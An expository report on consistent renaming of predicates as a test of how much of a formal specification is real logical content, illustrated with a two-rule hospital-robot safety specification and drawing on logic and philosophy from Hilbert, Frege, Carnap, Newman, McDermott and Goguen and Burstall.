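# Consistent renaming as a test of how much of a specification is formal content

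## What consistent renaming is and where the test came from

Consistent renaming replaces a symbol everywhere it occurs in a formal text with one other symbol, while keeping distinct symbols distinct. This report is concerned with formal specifications, which are sets of statements in a formal language that define which behaviour of a system is acceptable. Engineers have long written them for systems such as railway signalling and processors, and some researchers hope to write them for AI systems. The symbols in a specification usually look like ordinary words. A safety specification may contain "Harms" or "Consents", and readers bring everything they know about harm and consent to it, although the formulas may contain very little of that knowledge. If "G3" replaces "Harms" throughout, the symbol no longer prompts readers to use what they know about harm. Whatever they can still prove, check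 or follow did not depend on the choice of word.

### A two-line specification

Suppose a hospital puts a robot to work on its wards, and somebody writes two rules for it:

(1) Does(a) → Permitted(a)

(2) Permitted(a) ∧ Harms(a,p) → Consents(a,p)

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The letter a stands for an action and p for a person, and each line is meant to hold for every a and p. Line (1) means that every action the robot does is permitted. Line (2) means that if a permitted action harms a person, that person consents to it. Together, the two lines imply that the robot harms nobody without that person's consent.

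Does, Permitted, Harms and Consents are predicates, symbols for properties or relations. Does and Permitted take one argument each, while Harms and Consents take two, an action and a person. The specification's signature is the list of these symbols with their numbers of arguments: {Does/1, Permitted/1, Harms/2, Consents/2}. The arrow and the ∧ are not on the list because they belong to logic itself.

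An interpretation gives the symbols meaning by assigning objects, properties and relations to them. Suppose a very small world contains an injection, a floor-mopping and a patient, Ana. In one interpretation, Does is true of the injection only, and Permitted is true of the injection and the mopping. Harms is true of the pair (injection, Ana), since the needle hurts, and Consents is true of the same pair. Both lines of the specification are then true, so this interpretation is a model of it. If the pair is removed from Consents, line (2) is false, and the result is still an interpretation but no longer a model.

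The logic does not require an interpretation to follow the meanings of the English words. Let the objects be whole numbers, and read Does(a) as "a is divisible by 4", Permitted(a) as "a is even", Harms(a,p) as "p is a multiple of a" and Consents(a,p) as "a + p is even". Every number divisible by 4 is even, and if a is even, then its multiple p is even and so is a + p. Both lines are therefore true again, although this interpretation does not involve patients.

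The labelling keeps people from reading the rules that way. It is the natural-language explanation that comes with each symbol, such as "p consents to a" for Consents(a,p). The labelling is not part of the logic, and a theorem prover does not use it. It is also different from grounding, which is whatever outside the formulas determines when a predicate is true. The robot's action log could ground Does, and a signed form or an ethics committee's verdict could ground Consents. The two lines as printed have no grounding, so all four predicates are undefined primitives, which the specification uses without defining them or tying them to a measurement or procedure.

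Here is the same specification with G1 for Does, G2 for Permitted, G3 for Harms and G4 for Consents:

(1) G1(a) → G2(a)

(2) G2(a) ∧ G3(a,p) → G4(a,p)

Consistent renaming is easy to get wrong. If Harms and Consents both become G3, line (2) turns into G2(a) ∧ G3(a,p) → G3(a,p), which is true whatever the symbols mean and so no longer protects Ana. If Permitted becomes G2 in line (1) but G5 in line (2), the two lines no longer share a predicate, and we can't derive from them that the robot needs consent for the harm it does.

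### Bound variables and free names

Logicians and programmers often call two such versions "alpha-equivalent". In a loose sense of the term, sameness up to any consistent renaming, they are. The strict sense is narrower and concerns only bound variables. Written out in full, line (1) is

∀a (Does(a) → Permitted(a))

where ∀a means "for every a". The quantifier ∀a binds the letter a inside the brackets, and the letter does no work except to mark which places belong together. ∀x (Does(x) → Permitted(x)) is the same statement in other ink. Exactly defined, one step of alpha-conversion takes a part of a formula that has the form ∀x φ (or ∃x φ, "there is an x such that φ"), puts y for every free occurrence of x in φ, and changes the quantifier to match, on condition that y does not already occur in φ. Two formulas are alpha-equivalent when a finite chain of such steps leads from one to the other.

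The condition on y prevents capture. For example, ∀a ∃p Harms(a,p) means "every action harms somebody". Renaming p to x doesn't change the meaning. Renaming p to a gives ∀a ∃a Harms(a,a), where the inner quantifier binds both arguments, so the formula now means that something harms itself.

No quantifier in line (1) binds Does, so it is a free symbol whose meaning has to come from an interpretation. Replacing it with G1 moves the statement into a different signature, {G1/1, G2/1, G3/2, G4/2}. The old and new lines are then not logically equivalent, because logical equivalence requires the same truth value under every interpretation. An interpretation that covers both sets of symbols could make line (1) true of Does and Permitted while G1 holds of something that lacks G2. But if each new symbol has the same meaning as the one it replaced, the renamed lines are true exactly when the originals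 were. Logicians can prove this for formulas of any length.

The two ideas meet if one binds the predicate names as well. Second-order logic allows quantifiers over properties and relations, so one can write

∃D ∃P ∃H ∃C [ ∀a (D(a) → P(a)) ∧ ∀a ∀p (P(a) ∧ H(a,p) → C(a,p)) ]

D, P, H and C are now bound variables, so replacing D with an unused letter is alpha-conversion in the strict sense. A sentence of this form is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Its content differs from that of the original specification because it is true if any properties and relations fit the pattern, whereas whoever wrote the robot's rules meant four particular ones.

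### Signature, labelling and theory

Researchers who use machines to translate English into logic have faced the same distinctions, because they need to decide when a translation is right. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, survey the use of large language models for this task. They translate the sentence "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" as Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A,B). A reader can recover the signature from this formula, but not the fact that Cube means "is a cube" rather than "is a room". They then rename everything to get P₁(c₁) ∧ P₂(c₂) ∧ R(c₁,c₂), which they call "logically identical" to the original, though it gives no hint of the subject. The two formulas are identical under the correspondence just described. The paper's view is that "hints are not meanings", even though suggestive names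 are strong hints.

On their account, a formula needs a signature, a labelling, and a background theory, which is a set of further formulas that record general facts about the domain. For the blocks, one such formula might be ∀x (Cube(x) → ¬Tet(x)), which means that nothing is both a cube and a tetrahedron. They call the three components together an ontology, and note that other authors use that word more narrowly. Renaming affects the components differently. It changes only the symbols in the background theory, but the labelling is lost unless somebody keeps a table that pairs old names with new.

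The robot's two rules have no background theory, so nothing states that consent must come before the action or that an unconscious patient cannot give it. Most readers will supply both conditions from the word "Consents", but renaming removes them. The conditions would have survived if the author had written them as formulas, with a few more predicates for time and consciousness.

A formalisation can also be judged correct only if its symbols are labelled. For Brunello and colleagues, a formula is a right translation if, given the labelled meanings and the background theory, it holds exactly when the English sentence is true. Without labels, the formula has no meaning to compare with the sentence's. Yet in the literature they survey, the most common form of the task asks for the formula alone and leaves the labelling and theory implicit. They mention AI safety as one reason to care, since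 some safety proposals treat formal guarantees as essential and reliable translation would let people verify text on a large scale. Such a guarantee would cover the formula, but its relevance to actual harm would still depend on the labels.

Another of their examples concerns how much structure an author chooses to put into the signature. "Every student passed some exam" can become a formula with a relation Passed(x,y) between students and exams. It can also become ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)), where the exam appears only in the name of a one-place predicate, or a longer formula that includes grades. All three are defensible, but nobody can work out from the second which exam a student passed.

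The same thing can happen to the robot. Its author might have written a single rule, Does(a) → ¬HarmsWithoutConsent(a), where ¬ means "not". In English this sounds about as protective as lines (1) and (2). After renaming, it becomes G1(a) → ¬G6(a), which means only that no action has both of two properties. The two-line version, when renamed, still links a particular action, a particular person and a particular consent. How much a specification loses under renaming therefore depends partly on how much of its content the author put into the names.

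### McDermott's G0034

Renaming as a test of one's own claims began within AI, as self-criticism. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, described the field as having always been "on the border of respectability". Paine (2009), recommending the paper to working programmers in a piece with the same title, reports that McDermott attacked three bad habits of AI researchers and admitted to having them himself. The habit that concerns renaming is "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming a part of a program after what its author would like it to do.

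McDermott's example was a program whose main loop is named UNDERSTAND. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his warning that a researcher who picks that name is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince oneself or someone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

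Names like G0034 are a joking reference to gensyms, the fresh symbols that Lisp, the usual language of AI research at the time, can generate on demand. In the mailing-list post *Hygienic macros*, Schroeter (2001) describes them as "uniquely generated symbols for the purpose of macro expansion". A macro rewrites program text, and if it introduces a variable, a fresh name keeps that variable from colliding with one in the surrounding code. Such a collision is the capture problem from the discussion of alpha-equivalence. Gensyms were therefore a device for variables whose names do not matter, but McDermott used them to replace names that mattered a good deal.

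Even after renaming, the loop G0034 still takes in sentences and puts out answers, so a sceptic can try it on new ones. McDermott's other example, the entry IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), can't be run. It comes from semantic networks, which are diagrams in which labelled links join concepts. When STATE-OF-MIND is renamed, the entry becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "which looks much more dubious", as he put it. The robot's rules resemble the network because they can't be run either. If the hospital connected Harms to a procedure that returned verdicts, the rules would be more like the loop, because one could then examine the verdicts whatever Harms was called.

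McDermott also had a milder remedy. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, an entry on a programmers' wiki, quotes his complaint that the name of that early AI program had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction", and that its makers should have called it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher. Unlike an arbitrary symbol such as G0034, this name still describes the program, but it describes only what the program can do. The equivalent for a specification would be to replace Harms with something like RaisesHeartRateAbove120, if that is what the hospital's equipment checks.

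Mitchell argues that wishful names mislead the public and can unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems, even when the experts know the names are shorthand. IBM's scientists, for example, know that their question-answering system Watson does not read as people do. She extends the complaint to the names of tests, such as a set of language tasks called General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs overtook the human scores on such benchmarks, newspapers reported that machines now read better than people, which the tasks had never measured. It is hard to know how far such names mislead experts, and her evidence on that point is a handful of quotations. For specifications, the shorthand defence has a plainer weakness, because shorthand has to stand for a longer description. Watson's engineers could describe at length what the program did when it "read", but whoever wrote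 Harms(a,p) may have no longer description to give.

Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field, thought the vocabulary was largely the point of the work. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post on McDermott's phrase, he described the practical purpose of AI as building systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", such as planning or learning. He added that no conscious deception was involved. If he was right, replacing a system's names with meaningless ones removes much of what its builders set out to achieve.

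### Whether deleted names grow back

In the passage about happiness, McDermott changed one symbol but left HAPPINESS and IS-A, from which a reader can still guess a good deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, changed all the symbols in *Truly Part Of You* (2007). He observed that nobody who met G1071(G1072,G1073) could work out whether the program concerned happiness, apples or hamburgers, and wrote, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." McDermott had wanted to know whether a programmer would "still admire" the system after the change, whereas Yudkowsky asked whether the remaining symbols contain enough to restore what the renaming removed.

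He went on to apply it to people. Someone who has heard from a physicist that light is waves can answer "Waves!" when asked what light is made of, and may have learned only the answer. Yudkowsky's check is to imagine the belief deleted and ask whether one could regenerate it. A machine that can add could regenerate Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen, but a machine that merely stores that entry could not. A person who has watched a beaver chew a log will recognise the next beaver whether or not anybody calls it one. This last case is about grounding, because experience outside any list of sentences fixes the meaning.

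An early reply under Yudkowsky's post makes the good objection that tokens seldom occur in only one place. If the network also records that waves and light both produce interference patterns, one can recover "light is waves" after losing it. The commenter adds that although one fact about happiness does not define it, a great many might. The reply is right about lost statements. Given that G1 and G2 share the unusual property G3, one may guess that they are connected without knowing what any of the three stands for. But the guess does not reveal that G1 is light, and restoring the names would require recovering the subject matter in this way. Whether a large enough body of facts could make that possible is a harder question, which neither the post nor the reply settles.

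A reader has little chance of working out the original subject from only two renamed rules. G2 occurs twice in them and the other predicates once each. Someone who didn't know the source might well take them for the by-laws of a street market, because they exactly fit the pattern "every stall that trades has a licence, and if a licensed stall sells to a customer, it gives that customer a receipt".

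### Three questions to put to a renamed specification

Consistent renaming never changes the logic. The original rules yield Does(a) ∧ Harms(a,p) → Consents(a,p), and the renamed ones yield G1(a) ∧ G3(a,p) → G4(a,p) by the same steps. If a proof succeeds before the renaming and fails after it, either someone made a mistake in the renaming or the software was using the words.

A term is grounded if something outside the text fixes what it means. Renaming does not remove grounding. A program that computes Harms from an injury report returns the same verdicts when its author renames the predicate G3. Renaming does make a lack of grounding visible, because "Harms" looks as if its meaning is settled and "G3" does not. Some predicates can be grounded while others are not. For example, the hospital may have an excellent log for Does but nothing for Consents.

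Renaming usually makes a text plainly harder for a reader to use. An engineer maintaining the robot will not learn from G4(a,p) that somebody must ask Ana, and may not notice if a colleague has swapped G3 and G4 by mistake. This can happen even when a procedure fixes the meaning of every term exactly. McDermott worried about the reverse case, which also happens, where everybody finds the word Consents clear but the hospital cannot establish who has consented to what.

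## What logic preserves when predicates are renamed

The proof that renaming never changes the logic is short and uses two definitions. A specification is logically consistent if it has at least one model, so that all its statements can be true together. It entails a statement if that statement is true in every model of the specification. For example, the robot's two rules are consistent and entail Does(a) ∧ Harms(a,p) → Consents(a,p).

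The renaming theorem applies to renamings that are one-to-one, as every consistent renaming is, and that keep each symbol's number of arguments. Under such a renaming, a specification is consistent exactly when its renamed version is, and it entails a statement exactly when the renamed version entails the renamed statement.

### Models go to models

Any interpretation of the renamed signature {G1/1, G2/1, G3/2, G4/2} gives an interpretation of the original signature with the same objects. In the latter, Harms is true of exactly the pairs that G3 is true of, and the other three symbols are interpreted in the same way. Mathlib's *Language Maps*, part of the documentation of a mathematical library for the proof-checking program Lean, describes this as pulling a structure back along the map between the two languages. We must still prove that a renamed statement is true in the interpretation of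 the renamed signature exactly when the original statement is true in the pulled-back one.

The shortest formulas, such as G3(a,p) and Harms(a,p), agree because we built the interpretation that way. Longer formulas are built from shorter ones by adding "not", "and", "if … then" or a quantifier. The truth of ¬A depends only on the truth of A, and the truth of A ∧ B or A → B depends only on the truth of A and of B, so if the parts agree, the whole does too. A formula ∀a A is true when A is true of every object, and both interpretations have the same objects, so agreement passes from A to ∀a A, and likewise to ∃a A. Every formula is built in finitely many such steps, so the claim holds for all of them.

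If the renaming is one-to-one, the construction also works in reverse. Given an interpretation of the original signature, let G3 be true of whatever Harms is true of, and interpret the other new symbols in the same way. No new symbol gets two conflicting assignments, because no two old symbols are renamed to it. The interpretations of the two signatures therefore correspond one-to-one, and by the claim just proved, so do the models of the two specifications. If either specification has a model, so does the other, and a statement is true in all the models of one exactly when its counterpart is true in all the models of the other.

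### Proofs go to proofs

Engineers usually work with proofs, which they can write down, and seldom with the whole collection of models. Han and van Doorn (2020), in *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, used Lean to check that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute a famous conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. For that they had to define exactly what counts as a proof in first-order logic, and their definition has eight rules. One rule allows the step from A → B and A to B, and another allows the step from "for every x, A" to A with any term in place of x. The only predicate that any of the eight mentions is equality. A step that follows one of these rules therefore still follows it after renaming, as in this derivation of the consent requirement:

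| Step | Original | Renamed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does(a) | G1(a) | assumption |
| 2 | Harms(a,p) | G3(a,p) | assumption |
| 3 | Permitted(a) | G2(a) | step 1 and line (1) |
| 4 | Permitted(a) ∧ Harms(a,p) | G2(a) ∧ G3(a,p) | steps 3 and 2 |
| 5 | Consents(a,p) | G4(a,p) | step 4 and line (2) |

Equality is an exception because, like the arrow, it belongs to logic and has a fixed meaning. If someone renamed "=" to G9, the rule that lets equals replace equals would no longer apply to it.

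Lean has also checked the theorem. Mathlib's *Basics on First-Order Semantics* contains the claim about truth in corresponding interpretations, and its *First-Order Satisfiability* contains the result about consistency. Anderson's *Lemmas about satisfiability*, the note that accompanied this result when it was added to Mathlib, states that an injective (one-to-one) map of symbols does not change whether a theory is satisfiable. The theorem does not guarantee that a proving program will find the renamed proof as quickly. A program that tries symbols in alphabetical order, for instance, might search in a different order after renaming.

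### What goes wrong when two names merge

The proof about models used the one-to-one condition only for the backwards construction. If we rename both Harms and Consents to G3, every interpretation of the merged signature still pulls back to an interpretation of the original signature, but always one where Harms and Consents are true of the same pairs. An interpretation in which an action harms Ana without her consent no longer has a counterpart.

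Merging predicates leaves fewer interpretations to check, so more statements are true under all of them. Line (1) does not entail line (2), but it does entail the merged line (2), which is true under every interpretation. Goguen and Burstall (1992), in *Institutions*, prove that entailments carry over under any change of symbols, including mergers, but that an entailment between the translated statements need not have held between the originals.

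Merging can also create a contradiction. Suppose a risk assessment finds that mopping beside Ana's bed would harm her, because she would slip, and that she has not consented to it. Together with the two rules, this entails that the mopping is not permitted and that the robot does not do it. After the merger, the assessment reads G3(mopping, Ana) and ¬G3(mopping, Ana). Any statement follows from this contradiction, including that the robot mops. Merging cannot remove a contradiction, however. Mathlib has a proof that if the translated theory has a model, the original has one too, whether or not the map is one-to-one.

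Splitting one name into two, as when Permitted became G2 in one line and G5 in the other, can remove consequences but cannot add any. Merging G2 with G5 restores the proper rules, so the proper rules entail everything the split version does.

### The satisfaction condition

Goguen and Burstall wanted a result that did not depend on any one logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, they developed their approach in the late 1970s, when computer scientists were using a rapidly growing number of logical systems. They define an "institution" as a collection of signatures with maps between them, together with the sentences and the interpretations that belong to each signature and a relation ⊨ that holds between an interpretation and the sentences true in it. (They call all interpretations "models", whether or not they satisfy a given specification.) To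 count as an institution, a system has to meet what they call the satisfaction condition:

m′ ⊨ σ(e) if and only if σ(m′) ⊨ e

Here σ maps an old signature to a new one, e is a sentence in the old symbols, and m′ is an interpretation of the new symbols. On the left, σ(e) is e translated into the new symbols. On the right, σ(m′) is m′ pulled back to the old symbols, so interpretations move in the opposite direction from sentences. Suppose σ renames Harms to G3, e is Harms(injection, Ana), and G3 is true of the pair (injection, Ana) in m′. The left side holds because G3(injection, Ana) is true in m′, and the right side holds because Harms is true of the same pair in σ(m′). Goguen and Burstall sum this up in the slogan "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

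The slogan is weaker than it may seem. The condition concerns the truth of one sentence in one interpretation at a time. It does not require σ to be one-to-one, so it also holds for the merger of Harms and Consents, even though that merger changed what follows from what. Entailment is preserved in both directions if every old interpretation is the pull-back of some new one, which a one-to-one renaming guarantees.

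Their practical interest was in building large specifications out of small ones. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy has its own specification, in which Permitted means that a drug has a licence. Pasting the two texts together would accidentally merge the two predicates called Permitted unless one were renamed first. Makarov's *Predicate Logic with Definitions* proposes a language for writing mathematics for a proof checker, in which the computer handles this problem. Each symbol has a unique internal name, which the software can choose, and an external name for people to use, which is usually easier to remember and need not be unique.

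The condition holds well beyond the logic of the two robot rules. Goguen and Burstall proved it for first-order logic and several relatives. They expected much the same of modal logic and of temporal logic, which can express that consent comes before the action. Goguen's 2006 web page, also titled *Institutions*, lists many variants of modal and higher-order logic among the systems for which logicians have since proved the condition. He and Burstall also conjectured that the logics built into theorem provers were institutions, and added that if they were not, "they should be modified so that they are!"

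### Ten interpretations out of sixteen

For a single action and a single person, we can list everything the robot's rules allow. Each of the four predicates is then either true or false, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 interpretations, each with its own cell in the table.

| Harms | Consents | No action, not permitted | No action, permitted | Action, permitted | Action, not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
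| no | no | fits | fits | fits | breaks (1) |
| no | yes | fits | fits | fits | breaks (1) |
| yes | yes | fits | fits | fits | breaks (1) |
| yes | no | fits | breaks (2) | breaks (2) | breaks (1) |

Ten of the sixteen fit, and the robot acts in three of those ten. A table for G1 to G4 would have the same entries in the same places.

Suppose we know whether the robot acts, but nothing outside the text settles the other three predicates. The rules then never exclude acting, because we can always count the action as permitted and harmless. If the hospital instead settles Harms with an injury report and Consents with a signed form, there are four possible findings, and the rules exclude acting in only one, harm without consent. Permitted can stay open because the rules exclude acting in that case however we interpret Permitted.

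These two lines give no protection unless the meanings of both Harms and Consents are fixed. If the report establishes harm but Consents is open, we can still count the patient as consenting. If the form establishes that she refused but Harms is open, we can still count the action as harmless.

With n people and one action, 4ⁿ + 2·3ⁿ of the 4ⁿ⁺¹ interpretations fit the specification. If the action isn't permitted, the robot doesn't do it, and harm and consent can take any of 4 combinations for each person. If it is permitted, the robot may act or not, and each person has 3 acceptable combinations. For two people, 34 of the 64 interpretations fit. Once the meanings of Harms and Consents are fixed, there are sixteen possible findings about the two people, and the robot can't act in seven of them.

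### A family that obeys the robot's rules

Interpretations can also come from quite different subjects. Let the objects be people, and read the predicates like this:

- Does(a): a is a mother
- Permitted(a): a is female
- Harms(a,p): a is a parent of p
- Consents(a,p): a is the mother of p

Line (1) now means that every mother is female, and line (2) means that a female parent of p is the mother of p. Both are true, and so is everything they entail. The consent requirement becomes the statement that a mother who is a parent of p is the mother of p.

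Mathematicians rely on this freedom. Makarov gives it as a rule of inference that if certain objects satisfy the axioms of a theory, every theorem of the theory holds of them. A proof about groups therefore applies to every group. Someone writing a safety specification has the opposite interest, because the rules were supposed to be about patients, and correct deduction from them will never rule out the family. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman used the ease of finding such readings as a general objection to the idea that structure alone can fix what a theory is about.

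The family also has features that the rules do not require. Every mother of p is a parent of p, so in this reading Consents(a,p) implies Harms(a,p). On the ward, patients would then consent only to actions that harm them. The hospital could exclude the family by adding a patient who consents to a harmless action, but the enlarged specification would still have unintended readings, including the earlier one in whole numbers. In that reading, Consents is true of the pair (4,2) because 4 + 2 is even, and Harms is false of it because 2 is not a multiple of 4.

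### Symmetry between predicates

A specification may also leave two of its own predicates interchangeable. Swapping two predicate symbols is a symmetry if the resulting specification is logically equivalent to the original. Nothing in the formulas except their names then distinguishes the two predicates.

To test a swap, we only need to check that each rewritten rule follows from the original rules. Goguen and Burstall showed that if the listed rules pass this check, all their consequences pass too. We don't need to check the reverse direction, because swapping twice restores the original.

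The two-line specification has no such symmetry. Swapping Does and Permitted would turn line (1) into the claim that the robot does everything it is permitted to do. Swapping Harms and Consents would require every permitted action to harm anyone who consents to it. Each predicate therefore has a distinct formal role, but as the family shows, that role does not determine the predicate's meaning.

A near-symmetry appears once we allow negation. Write ¬Consents wherever line (2) has Harms, and ¬Harms wherever it has Consents:

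Permitted(a) ∧ ¬Consents(a,p) → ¬Harms(a,p)

This is the contrapositive of line (2), and line (1) is unchanged because it contains neither predicate. The substitution isn't a pure renaming, because it replaces a symbol with a negated formula, but it preserves the rules. In the table, it swaps the row for harm with consent and the row for neither harm nor consent, and leaves the other two unchanged. A painful injection that Ana agreed to and a harmless mopping that nobody asked her about have the same standing under these rules. Someone who saw only G3 and G4 could label G3 "p has not consented to a" and G4 "a does not harm p", and would have an equally good safety rule.

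A genuine symmetry appears as soon as the hospital adds a predicate for deception and treats it just like harm:

(3) Permitted(a) ∧ Deceives(a,p) → Consents(a,p)

Swapping Harms and Deceives turns line (2) into line (3) and vice versa, so the set of three rules stays the same. The signature allows 2 × 6 = 12 ways to permute symbols that take the same number of arguments, but only this swap and the permutation that changes nothing preserve the rules. If there were five predicates, each with the same rule as Harms, 120 permutations would preserve them.

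Suppose a colleague swaps the two entries in the table that pairs G-symbols with meanings, and the hospital then connects its injury report to the symbol meant for deception and its deception check to the symbol meant for harm. No proof fails, and the robot's behaviour stays the same because harm and deception both require consent. The behaviour changes once somebody adds a rule that bans deception outright, Permitted(a) → ¬Deceives(a,p). The ban now applies to whatever the injury report detects, so the robot may no longer give Ana the injection she agreed to, but it may still deceive anybody who consents.

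### What the remaining structure is good for

The structure that survives renaming is enough to find contradictions. Suppose the hospital also insists that the robot give an emergency injection i to an unconscious patient u, Does(i), and grants that the needle hurts, Harms(i,u), and that u has not consented, ¬Consents(i,u). The first two statements and the rules imply Consents(i,u), which contradicts the third. An engineer could find the same contradiction from G1(i), G3(i,u), ¬G4(i,u) and the renamed rules without knowing what the symbols stand for. The hospital would need to know what they stand for to decide which statement to give up.

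Gaps show up in the same way. Han and van Doorn describe the usual way to show that axioms do not prove a statement, which is to construct a model of the axioms in which the statement is false. For small specifications, the table of sixteen provides such models. In one of them, the robot acts, the action is harmless and the person has not consented, so the rules do not require the robot to ask before doing something harmless. A hospital that expected the word "Consents" to cover this would need another rule.

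Unintended readings can also show what the rules don't require. The rules don't oblige the robot to do everything that is permitted, which would be the statement Permitted(a) → Does(a). In the family reading, this statement means that every female is a mother, which is false even though both rules are true.

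## Whether structure alone can fix what a term means

A family can satisfy the robot's two rules, but a longer list of rules might exclude the family, the whole numbers and every other unintended reading, so that "Harms" could only mean harm. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about whether this is possible since 1899, when David Hilbert published new axioms for geometry.

### Hilbert's beer mugs and Frege's watch

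Hilbert held that the axioms define the terms "point", "line" and "plane", so he did not begin by explaining what they mean. For example, he introduced "between" as the name of some relation among the points on a line and then listed axioms for it, including that if B lies between A and C, it also lies between C and A. Hudson (2005), in *alleged Hilbert quote*, traces his best-known remark on the subject, that one must always be able to say "tables, chairs, beer-mugs" in place of "points, lines, planes", to a biographical essay from 1935. Hudson also passes on a historian's warning that people usually misunderstand the remark and that Hilbert may not have thought it through.

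Hilbert's letters are better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* quotes one from December 1899, in which he told the logician Gottlob Frege that every theory is "only a scaffolding or schema of concepts". He could use "points" to mean "love, law, chimney-sweep", as long as the axioms held of them. According to the encyclopedia, axioms with n reinterpretable terms define one n-place relation, which holds of exactly those combinations of n meanings that make every axiom true. The robot's rules have four such terms. The relation they define holds of the family's four meanings (mother, female, parent of, mother of), and also of the hospital's four as long as the robot follows the rules.

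Frege thought that Hilbert's axioms could not define the terms in them. In a 1903 essay, translated as *On the Foundations of Geometry* (Frege, 1960), he compared the axioms to a system of equations with several unknowns and no guarantee that a solution exists or is unique. He gave the example of trying to decide whether his watch is a point. Hilbert's first axiom is that two distinct points always determine a straight line. To apply it to the watch, Frege would already need another point, and would need to know what a straight line is and what "determine" means. He found the other axioms no more helpful.

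Frege made the same complaint with an example from arithmetic. By Gauss's definition, 2 and 8 are congruent modulo 3 because 3 divides their difference. Frege wrote a mock definition in Hilbert's manner: numbers stand in certain relations called "congruent", every number is congruent to itself, two numbers are congruent if the first is congruent to a third number that is congruent to the second, and adding congruent numbers to congruent numbers gives congruent sums. Nobody can tell from this whether 2 is congruent to 8, because the axioms hold both for equality, under which 2 and 8 are not congruent, and for the relation that holds between any two numbers, under which they are.

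Frege thought Hilbert had confused two levels of concept. Objects fall under a first-level concept, as 2 falls under "prime number". A second-level concept applies to concepts, as "there is at least one" applies to "prime number" in "there is a prime number". Frege argued that Hilbert's axioms could define at most a second-level concept. Euclid's concept of a point would fall within it, but so would "pair of numbers of a certain kind", which Hilbert used as a reading of "point". Similarly, the robot's rules describe a kind of foursome, and harm belongs to only one of the foursomes that fit.

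Frege also objected that a sentence that helps define a word cannot state a fact with that word, because the sentence is then true by definition. This objection matters more for safety rules than it did for geometry. Suppose the robot injects a patient, Ben, against his will. If "Harms" means whatever makes line (2) true, then the injection did not harm Ben and the robot followed the rules. To catch the violation, the hospital needs a meaning for "Harms" that does not come from the rule the robot must obey.

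Frege and Hilbert also disagreed about consistency. In an example from the encyclopedia, "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream" are consistent in Hilbert's sense, since one can reinterpret the words so that both sentences are true. But a nightmare is a dream, so the sentences contradict each other when the words have their usual meanings. Likewise, a theorem prover given Kills(a,p) and ¬Harms(a,p) will derive no contradiction, even though killing someone harms them. On one interpretation, Frege rejected Hilbert's consistency proofs for this reason. On another, he misunderstood them. It is hard to choose between the two because Frege never explicitly made the argument from meanings.

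In 1906 Frege sketched a method close to consistent renaming. It replaces each non-logical term with another of the same grammatical type. If the replacement makes some statements true and another false, that other statement does not follow from them. Frege's replacement terms already have meanings, whereas G3 has none, so his method works more like the family reading. According to the encyclopedia, the method might well have given Hilbert's results in a rich enough language, but Frege never returned to it.

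### Carnap's railway map

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who had studied with Frege, was more hopeful about structure. In the *Aufbau* (1928), he wanted to put every scientific statement into purely structural terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes his method as using definitions to translate statements step by step until only basic concepts and basic individuals remain. Carnap illustrated structural description with a railway map of Eurasia that shows which stations have a line between them but has no names and is not to scale.

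A much smaller network shows how a traveller could restore the names. Let five stations A, B, C, D and E lie along one line, and let a sixth, F, have tracks to B and C. Only B and C have three tracks, and of those two only B is next to a terminus. Of the termini, A and E, only A is next to a three-track station. D and F have two tracks each, and only D is next to a terminus. Every station therefore has a description that mentions only tracks and fits no other station. If two stations on the real map had the same description, Carnap proposed adding relations other than rail connections until their descriptions differed.

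But the traveller knows that the lines on the map stand for railway tracks. Without that information, the map could equally well describe six people and their friendships. A structural description picks out an item within a network when we know which relation forms the network, but Carnap wanted to eventually remove the names of relations as well.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that what we know of the physical world, beyond our own perceptions, is its structure. Max Newman objected in his review of the book, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). His objection rests on a short piece of mathematics that applies directly to Ramsey sentences.

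The objects in the earlier model of the robot's rules are an injection, a mopping and Ana. We can replace them, in that order, with any three things, such as Mercury, Venus and Mars. The Ramsey sentence of the two rules has the variables D, P, H and C in place of the four predicates. If D is true of Mercury, P of Mercury and Venus, and both H and C of the pair (Mercury, Mars), the planets fit the pattern exactly as the original objects did, so the Ramsey sentence is true of them.

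The general proof uses the same steps. Let a theory have a model with n objects, and let X be any collection of n things. Let φ be a one-to-one pairing between the objects and the things. For each predicate R with k arguments, define Rφ to be true of φ(d₁), …, φ(dₖ) exactly when R is true of d₁, …, dₖ. The shortest formulas then have the same truth values in X as in the model, and so do longer formulas, by the same argument as in the proof about renaming. Every axiom of the theory is therefore true in X. The number n may be infinite. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004) gives a version for larger collections, in which a copy of the model fills part of X.

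The proof relies on the standard reading of second-order logic, which counts any set of pairs as a relation, whether or not the pairs have anything in common. On that reading, a Ramsey sentence with no remaining predicates can restrict only how many things there are. The Ramsey sentence of the robot's two rules does not restrict even that, because choosing D, P, H and C to be true of nothing makes it true of any collection.

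Ketland's example is a theory that the instants of time, ordered by "before", have the same order as the real numbers. Its Ramsey sentence states that some set of entities has that order under some relation. This is true as long as there are enough entities, even if they have no connection with time. Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that his claims about structure, as he had stated them, were either false or trivial.

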